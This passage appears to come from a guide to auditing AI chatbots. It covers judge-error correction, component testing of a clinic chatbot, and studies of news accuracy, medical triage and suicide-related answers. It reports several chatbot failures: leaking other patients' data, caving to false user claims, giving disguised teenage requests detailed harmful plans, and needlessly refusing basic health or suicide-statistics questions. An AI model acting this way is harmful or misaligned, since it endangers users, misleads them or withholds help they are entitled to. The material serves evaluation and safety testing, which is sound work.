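true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2%, so about 82 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. The judge caught 74 of them and also marked down 46 of the 918 right answers, for a total of 120 answers marked wrong. With this judge, the raw figure is too high when fewer than a third of the answers are wrong, and too low above that.

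*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. But researchers who use model judges routinely report the raw score without a correction or a margin of error, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

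The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives the clinic a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 13%, so the clinic can't be sure whether the chatbot meets its 5% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 100 right answers. If the doctors had ignored the judge and graded 200 randomly chosen chatbot answers, the margin would have been about 4 percentage points either way, narrower than with the judge's help. The judge becomes more useful when the clinic wants to test successive versions of the chatbot, because it can grade thousands of new answers without the doctors having to start again.

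Reusing the doctors' verdicts is safe only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if a new version gives more or fewer wrong answers. But if the new version writes longer answers and the judge rates long answers more favorably, its sensitivity may fall without anyone noticing. The doctors may also have had to write some of the 100 wrong answers themselves, since the chatbot produces few, and invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

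The formula is unreliable when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. The formula can even give a negative rate, as it would if the clinic's judge had marked only 4% of answers wrong. Lee and colleagues treat negative rates as zero.

### Finding the faulty part

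The clinic decides not to release the chatbot yet. Its doctors read the 120 answers that the judge marked down and confirm that 74 are wrong, but they can't tell why from the replies alone. To find out, the clinic needs component testing, which means examining the parts of the application separately or switching one off to see what changes. An outside tester would need more than black-box access to do this.

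The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds relevant passages in the leaflets and the language model writes an answer from them. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam. A student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. For each wrong answer, the clinic checks which passages the search tool found. In 50 cases the tool found the wrong passage, often from an old leaflet that nobody had deleted. In the other 24, it found the right passage, but the model misread or ignored it. Deleting old leaflets will help only with the first group. The clinic should also check some correct answers, because the model can answer correctly from memory after the search has failed, but may get the next question wrong.

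The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model, such as never to reveal other patients' details. The clinic runs the same 200 leakage tests with and without it. The chatbot reveals another patient's data 30 times without the instructions and 4 times with them, which is a large improvement, but it still fails the hard gate. The better remedy is to stop the search tool from opening any record except the logged-in patient's, because the model can't reveal data it doesn't receive. IMDA likewise considers keeping sensitive data out of an application the most effective protection.

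Filters screen messages before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. Many score each text and block it if the score is above a threshold, so they involve the same trade-off as the sepsis alarm. The clinic finds that its filter has blocked several questions about breast lumps as sexual content. Before raising the threshold, the clinic checks whether the questions scored just above it or far above it. If they scored far above it, a different filter may work better than a different threshold.

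After these repairs, the clinic runs all the tests again, because fixing one problem can cause another. For instance, stricter privacy instructions might lead the chatbot to refuse to tell patients their own appointment times.

### What a run without failures proves

In the new run, the clinic asks 300 different questions about symptoms and medicines, and its doctors find no dangerous answers. The chatbot passes the hard gate, but its true rate of dangerous answers may still be above zero.

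Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. Each answer then has a 99% chance of being safe, and the chance that all 300 are safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. If patients ask 2,000 such questions a month, that would mean ten dangerous answers.

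A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults but far too few to show that a serious failure is rare. The kit also repeats a mistaken claim from a guest article in the pilot report that about 10,000 prompts can detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

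The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what patients will ask. Thirty questions in ten wordings each don't amount to 300 independent tests, because a chatbot that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too. The 1% limit also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker keeps trying messages until one works, rather than picking them at random, so even a very rare weakness may be easy to exploit.

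### What testers learned from real applications

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist firms to test AI applications, including a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. The testers had to come from outside the organisations that had built or deployed the applications. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot's report offers practical lessons but no evidence of how safe the applications were.

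Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Public benchmarks were little help in checking answers drawn from a company's own documents, and even organisations with historical records had to prepare them first. Changi General Hospital, for example, had patient records but needed experts to add the correct answers. Most testers had a few hundred test cases, too few to rule out failure rates much below 1%. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

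The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. A general score for summary quality could have missed a decisive mistake, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, so the testing firm, Softserve, added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted with the correct ones, and the other ran those facts through the medical guidelines' decision tree to see what they implied. Both used ordinary code instead of a model judge, so they avoided the judge's errors and helped locate the cause of a bad recommendation.

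Tests designed for one application also found faults that general tests would probably have missed. The testing firm Vulcan tested a manufacturer's chatbot that answered staff questions in several languages, and found that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Retrieval made the chatbot's answers more relevant but gave it more confidential material to leak. Testers of a public health chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts. They concluded that tests needed to include realistic user behaviour as well as artificial prompts.

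Testers used model judges for 13 or 14 of the applications (the report gives both figures), and most checked them extensively against human verdicts. AI Verify Foundation found that organisations accepted the need for experts in principle but underestimated how much of the experts' time testing would take. Experts had to choose which risks to test, write or correct the reference answers, check the judges and interpret the results. For a small clinic, the doctors' time may well limit testing more than the cost of the software does.

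## Incorrect information: chatbots on news and civic facts

The clinic could check its chatbot against its own leaflets. A general chatbot that answers questions about elections, benefits or the news has no such fixed reference, and an answer that was right last month may be wrong today. An auditor therefore has to research the correct answers, keep them up to date and ask the chatbot the questions again.

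The British fact-checking charity Full Fact does this in its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' trade article *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. It then graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned disputed subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published the questions with its own benchmark answers.

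The graders used five criteria. Factuality means the answer is accurate, and timeliness means it is current. Transparency means the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty. Consistency means it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility means it gives balanced information on democratic questions without amplifying false claims.

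Full Fact's introduction to the results calls them mixed but gives no overall error rate. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one answer for the whole UK, so a reader in Cardiff might follow a rule that applies only in England. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

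Repeating 22 questions daily gives detailed information about those questions but little about any others. The Open Data Institute instead helped to build a set of more than 22,000 questions and answers, generated from the British government's website. It used the set to test how often 11 models were right, how often they declined to answer and how wordy they were. That many answers could not be graded by hand, and generated questions may not resemble what people type. Even so, the institute also concluded that high variance in the answers undermines trust.

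### Why auditors repeat the question

If a chatbot's answers change from day to day, whether it passes a one-day audit depends on which day it is tested. The think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, according to Local Government Lawyer. A test like that can find errors but can't show whether they are occasional or permanent. Suppose a chatbot gets each of 22 questions wrong one day in ten. An audit on any one day will find about two errors, and an audit the next day will probably find two different ones. Either auditor might conclude that the chatbot answers the other 20 questions reliably.

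*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models succeed at tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 groups of four similar prompts, 544 in all, and had 18 models answer each prompt six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their calculated chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16, four to each prompt in a group, averaged 86%.

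If a model got c of its n answers to a prompt right, the chance that k answers picked from them are all right is:

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If five of six answers are right, 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one, so the chance that all four are right is 33%. The researchers multiplied the results for the four prompts in each group. A model that made one mistake in a group's 24 answers would score 96% on single tries but only 33% on consistency.

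Small differences between models on single tries therefore become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). If Astra's mistakes had been spread randomly across its answers, its consistency score would have been only about 70%, but they were concentrated on a few prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts with mixed results. A user can catch a mixed result by asking again, but an error that the model repeats every time will look more credible.

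The arithmetic applies to any audit, but these percentages aren't estimates for civic facts. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model had already got wrong and gave the models no access to web search, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

When auditors ask a chatbot the same question every day, its answer may change by chance, because the model was updated, because the chatbot found a new web page, or because the fact itself changed. Repeating the question on the same day shows how much of the variation is due to chance, as in the paired tests of hiring models.

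In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact reporters asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them, then asked again afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model corrected some answers and cited the new articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the changes. Other corrections were less complete. Grok's first answer about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, attributed an invented remark to him. A later answer omitted the remark but incorrectly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

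### Checking an answer claim by claim

The clinic split its chatbot's answers into claims and compared them with a leaflet. Without a leaflet, the auditor also has to find the evidence and check any sources the chatbot cites. Suppose somebody asks how to get a heating grant in an invented town, and the chatbot replies:

> The grant is £300 a year (page A). People over 65 can claim it (page B). They have to apply by 31 March (page A), at the town library (page B). The council pays within ten days.

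The auditor first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with "the heating grant". Next, the auditor looks for evidence, preferably the council's own rules as they stood on the day of the answer, and saves a copy in case the page changes. The auditor then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Finally, the auditor opens every page the chatbot cited to see whether it contains the claim.

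| Claim | Evidence | Label | Is the claim on the cited page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant is £300 a year | The council cut it to £250 in April | Contradicted | Yes, page A is last year's notice |
| People over 65 can claim it | They can, if their income is below £20,000 | Supported | Yes, but page B also gives the income limit |
| The deadline is 31 March | The council's current rules confirm this | Supported | No, page A has no deadline |
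| People apply at the library | The council accepts only online applications | Contradicted | No, page B gives a web address |
| The council pays within ten days | The council has published no payment time | Unverifiable | The chatbot cited no page |

Each claim has a different fault. The amount is outdated, but an auditor who checked only the citation would have passed it. The age rule lacks context that a reader with a good pension needs. The deadline is correct but its citation is false, so a reader who tries to confirm it will fail. The claim about the library is false. The payment time may turn out to be right, but the chatbot had no basis for it and should have said that it didn't know.

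Some of these labels are debatable. A strict grader could mark the age rule as contradicted, because many people over 65 can't claim the grant. To catch omissions, the auditor also needs a list of the points a complete answer must include, such as the five instructions in the clinic's leaflet. A model judge can do some of this work, with the risks described in the last section.

The auditor then has to decide what to count. Two of the five claims are false (40%), three lack support (60%), and all five have some fault. If the auditor counts answers instead of claims, this is one answer with an error. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with three claims has a 14% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance. Counting answers can therefore make a chatbot that writes long answers look much worse than one that writes short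 answers with the same error rate per claim.

### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger audit of answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. These were real questions from audiences, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?"

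Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which means adding words that imply a point of view not found in the source. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The toolkit that the EBU published with the study defines a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user". This test is sensible but depends on judgement, so journalists in 22 newsrooms may not all have applied it in the same way.

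| | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini did so badly because its answers often had no sources, or had sources that didn't support them. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would have been about 34%.

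Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Other errors were small but consequential. Gemini wrote that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, when the new law banned selling and supplying them.

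The chatbots were particularly weak at handling quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity altered one quote and apparently invented two others when asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions on local and national issues. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation in one answer when the accurate reply was a simple "we don't know".

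The results also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor could therefore raise or lower the overall rate considerably by changing the mix of questions.

The study's design may have made the chatbots' sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use, because each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article about Yle. It probably wouldn't have cited that article to a user who hadn't asked for Yle's material.

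### One set of answers, several headlines

The EBU could have truthfully reported any of these failure rates for the same answers:

| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, however small | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| A significant lack of context | 14% |

Most news reports led with the 45% figure. A reader who takes it to mean that nearly half of the answers were false will think factual errors were more than twice as common as they were.

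The gap was even wider in a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Bias and poor sources matter in an election, but they are harder to judge than factual errors.

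The number of errors in Full Fact's earlier trial depends on how they are counted. Full Fact reported 39 major errors in five months, which is the number of entries in its published list, but many entries cover several models. Counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers. Neither number gives an error rate, because Full Fact didn't publish how many questions it asked.

Auditors also have to decide how to score a refusal. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat circulating false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of replies containing false information had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. The EBU notes that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year.

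| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 18% | 35% |
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Remaining replies | 51% | 65% |
| False information as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

If the remaining replies were acceptable, chatbots gave more good answers as well as more false ones. An auditor who counts no answer as a failure would report an improvement, from 49% failures to 35%. But for questions about breaking news, false information seems clearly worse than no answer, so NewsGuard was right to be concerned. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the share with false information rose from 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling.

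### Leading questions and persistent users

NewsGuard's rates don't describe what an ordinary curious user gets, because only some of its prompts are neutral. Others assume that the false claim is true or imitate somebody trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mixture as reflecting the full range of users. The mixture is reasonable for a stress test, but the combined rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor includes.

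Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, discusses NewsGuard's latest quarterly result alongside work by two other teams. NewsGuard found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked four chatbots five questions about the war in Ukraine, and nearly a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. In a second study, ISD tested ten chatbots and companion apps in simulated conversations that moved towards extremism, and found that safeguards did not tighten meaningfully as the prompts became more extreme.

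The third team, the Norwegian company Factiverse, tested nine models on conspiracy theories about the 2011 terror attacks in Norway. The models mostly got the facts right but often discussed them poorly. In the worst pattern, which Factiverse calls "reject, then launder", a model condemns the violence and then presents the ideology behind it as respectable.

Jordaan concludes that chatbots usually catch a single hostile prompt but miss a patient, sympathetic one. This is plausible, but the three teams measured different things. A chatbot can cite Russian state media to refute it, so ISD's figure is not a rate of false information. The answers behind Factiverse's finding could pass a claim-by-claim check, since every sentence might be true. The finding depends on a judgement about framing, where graders are more likely to disagree. Factiverse also sells software for detecting claims.

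Persistence also worked in tests by researchers backed by UNESCO and University College London. All 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users challenged them, according to International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). An auditor who doesn't challenge a model's first answer would miss this inconsistency.

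The American broadcaster NPR got a more favourable result when it worked with NewsGuard to test false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines is valuable because someone who gives up on a chatbot will probably use a search engine instead, and the other audits lack this baseline.

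### When publishers grade their rivals

The journalists who graded the answers in the EBU's study work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. The EBU's report asks for more control over how assistants use publishers' content and more prominent links to it, and a high error rate helps its case. In July 2026 an EBU manager complained that AI companies were "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which cited the 45% figure in support.

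The study's organisers anonymised the answers before journalists graded them, according to the newsletter Popular Information. This makes the comparison between assistants fairer, because a grader who disliked Google could not easily have marked Gemini down. But the journalists could still have been too strict with all four assistants. That risk is greatest for context and editorialising, where the grader compares an answer with a professional ideal, and least for errors that anyone can verify, such as the name of the pope.

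Other evaluators find the same kinds of error. When the consumer group Which? tested chatbots on everyday questions, the best scored only 67% for accuracy. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, also published the favourable comparison with search engines. Publishers' interests therefore don't seem to account for the errors, though they may have inflated the error rates.

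A better design would have had the graders also assess short news summaries by journalists, without knowing which texts came from an assistant. The EBU could then have reported how much worse the assistants were than journalists. Adding graders from outside the news industry would also have shown whether journalists are unusually strict graders.

### Results for models that people no longer use

Companies can always object that an audit tested an old product. Google made this objection to Full Fact's trial, which included two models from Google's Gemini 2.5 generation as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google added that Full Fact had used a developer channel, not the website that most people use, and that the website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI also said that the test didn't match the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media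 posts, not the images or videos.

These are fair criticisms of the trial as a guide to what ordinary users see, especially for questions about images. But Google's retest is weak evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when articles debunking the claims were already online. Full Fact had also found errors in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's newest generation at the time. The charity said it could not tell which version people were using in the app, so the companies could resolve part of their own objection by disclosing the version.

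The EBU's figures are older still. The BBC's part of the study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Kelly and colleagues were testing GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 by November 2026. The 45% therefore describes assistants as of mid-2025, not today's.

The BBC's data give only limited evidence on whether newer assistants are more accurate. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the z-test used for the hiring software gives about 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, which chance could explain (z is about 1.6). Between rounds, the BBC also changed some of its questions and switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, so even the larger fall doesn't measure the models' progress alone.

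Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, which should make such comparisons easier if it keeps asking the same questions. However, it publishes its questions and benchmark answers so that others can check its work, and a company could correct its chatbot's answers to those 22 questions without improving any others. Kelly and colleagues avoid this by keeping about 80% of their prompts private, but that makes their results harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the questions after each round, then replace some with new ones of the same kind and keep enough old ones to measure change.

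## Harmful suggestions: chatbots on emergencies and self-harm

An answer can be factually accurate and still give dangerous advice. A chatbot may describe an asthma attack correctly but tell a patient who needs emergency care to see a doctor the next day. An auditor looking for harmful suggestions therefore has to judge what a reply would lead someone to do, which depends on who is asking and how urgent the problem is.

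OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. One of its purposes is triage, or advising people how urgently they need care. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing the service two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

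### 960 answers about invented patients

The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results. Three physicians independently graded all 60 texts against clinical guidelines, using four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). They accepted only one level for half of the texts and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

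The researchers then varied four details, as in a paired test: the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 versions of each text and 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to answer each version in a new conversation by choosing one letter.

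When only one level was right, it chose correctly in 93% of answers for level B and 77% for level C, but in only 35% for level A and 48% for level D. Since A is the least urgent level, its errors there were all too cautious. In most of them it sent a patient who could have stayed at home to a scheduled appointment, and in none did it send one to the emergency department. Errors at level D are more dangerous because they understate the urgency of the most urgent cases, which can be fatal.

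The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, all of which came from four texts about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% is very uncertain, because 16 versions of one asthma attack aren't 16 independent tests. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health advised going to hospital in all 128 answers. Including these answers would have lowered the under-triage rate to 17%.

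In borderline cases, 13% of answers shifted to a different level when other people's opinions were included, compared with 3% when they weren't. Race and sex made no significant difference. However, the result for race is compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more, so the test can't rule out a racial gap.

A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared unpredictably. One invented patient had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line. Only four of 14 texts about suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner. Replies without it could still recommend professional help.

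### OpenAI's reply and a repeat of the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the service for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt didn't allow follow-up questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same 60 texts, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had the texts rewritten the way a patient might phrase them, with the same facts.

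| Wording | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One letter | 21% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters, but letting the models answer freely raised the measured failure rate. One reason is that same-day care falls between C and D on the lettered scale. A typical free-text reply told the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if a home test gave a bad result. The two models that converted these replies to letters usually chose C, which counted as a miss. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, free text lowered the failure rate instead. Three models recommended emergency care every time in free text but chose the emergency letter in at most 24% of runs.

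A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text replies considered 20 of them safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. One physician's opinion doesn't overturn the grades of three, but it makes the 52% harder to defend, because 28 of the 33 failures were about asthma. The 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use. The asthma result still matters because all six models tended to rate the symptoms-only version below an emergency in every format.

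### Defining harm and grading it

An auditor can avoid some of these disputes by writing down what counts as harm, and how bad each kind is, before the test begins. An invented scale for health advice might look like this:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe and useful | Sends a patient with a stroke to hospital |
| 1 | Unhelpful | Refuses to explain what a stroke is |
| 2 | Harmful | Delays a patient who needs a doctor today until next week |
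| 3 | Severe | Tells a patient with a stroke to rest at home |

The auditor can then set a separate limit for each level, such as no failures at level 3. Averaging the scores instead could hide a level 3 failure. A chatbot that gave 99 perfect answers and one at level 3 would average 0.03, a better score than that of a chatbot that gave 96 perfect answers and four that were merely unhelpful.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison published in November 2026, reports severe under-triage separately from the overall rate. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of 150 answers to questions about breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For the 50 high-risk questions, the rates were 8% and 22%. Severe under-triage occurred once for ChatGPT-5.5 and five times for Grok, too few cases to establish a difference between the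 two models.

Graders also have to agree. The usual measure is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 replies as harmful, and five of those replies are the same. They agree on 90 replies, but if they had each marked 10 at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

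The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed with a kappa of 0.90. All three co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, which may have helped them agree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 outside clinicians graded 112 psychiatric cases with a kappa of 0.50. Psychiatric urgency is harder to judge because there is no blood test for it. An auditor can allow for such disagreement by accepting either of two neighbouring levels when the clinicians are split, as these researchers did in a second analysis.

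The 15 chatbots rated 5.5% of the psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, always by one level. Their answers often noted that the patient was deteriorating but treated the absence of an obvious sign, such as active suicidal intent, as reassuring. Of all their errors, 97% were too cautious. These errors matter too, because someone with a mild problem who is sent to an emergency department may wait for hours and trust the chatbot less next time. Confidence ratings would not have helped identify the missed emergencies, because they were high for every one.

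### Thirty questions about suicide

For questions about suicide, an auditor has to check that a chatbot withholds dangerous details and that it doesn't turn away people who need information. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues tested both with 30 questions, from requests for statistics to questions about lethal methods. Thirteen clinicians had used a five-level scale to rate how risky each question was to answer.

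The same group repeated the test in March 2026 and reported it in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They put every question to each of five chatbots 100 times through the ordinary website and 100 times through the API, which other companies use to build products on a model, and collected 30,000 replies. They used a model to classify whether each reply answered the question directly, and its classifications matched those of human graders on 96% of a sample.

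On the websites, the chatbots directly answered 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48% of high-risk ones. Through the API, they directly answered 25% and 80%. Some of the protection evidently comes from instructions and filters that the companies add to their own products. A firm that builds a game or a wellbeing app on the same model may lack that protection unless it adds its own instructions and filters.

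The 4.6% is an average over six questions, but a single question about lethality produced 125 of the 138 direct answers. Gemini's website answered it directly 83 times out of 100, while Claude's never did. On the other five questions, the five websites together gave direct answers only 0.5% of the time. The average therefore makes a serious, repairable fault on one question look like a small risk on all six.

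Whether a chatbot answers directly doesn't determine whether its reply is safe. When somebody with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, clinicians want a direct answer that gives a crisis line. Grok gave no direct answers in 200 replies to two such requests on its website, but it answered directly in all 200 replies through the API. Some of the website's replies may have pointed to a crisis service, which the judge counted as indirect, but a person in distress could easily read them as a refusal.

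Needless refusals were more common in the 2025 test. Gemini declined even basic questions about suicide statistics, and ChatGPT answered high-risk questions slightly more often than low-risk ones (78% against 73%), according to Psychiatric News (2025). In the 2026 test, ChatGPT's website appropriately answered low-risk questions more often than high-risk ones (100% against 41%).

### Invented teenagers

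The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tests what chatbots tell children. In its newest test, researchers set up ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% after they disguised risky requests, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Earlier, in March 2026, the group and CNN posed as 13-year-olds to test ten chatbots on violence, and eight helped plan attacks (IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*).

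The method dates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025). Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They recorded conversations with ChatGPT of up to two hours, each guided by 20 prepared prompts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly and classed 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, Education Week (2025) reported. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in an article published by PBS, that ChatGPT typically warned against the behaviour but then gave detailed plans for it.

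This 53% and McBain's percentages measure different things. McBain's group included harmless questions and measured whether the chatbot became more careful as the risk rose. The Center chose prompts likely to bring out harmful replies, so its figure measures how well the safeguards work against such prompts. It gives little indication of how often a typical teenager gets a harmful reply. The Center also didn't measure needless refusals.

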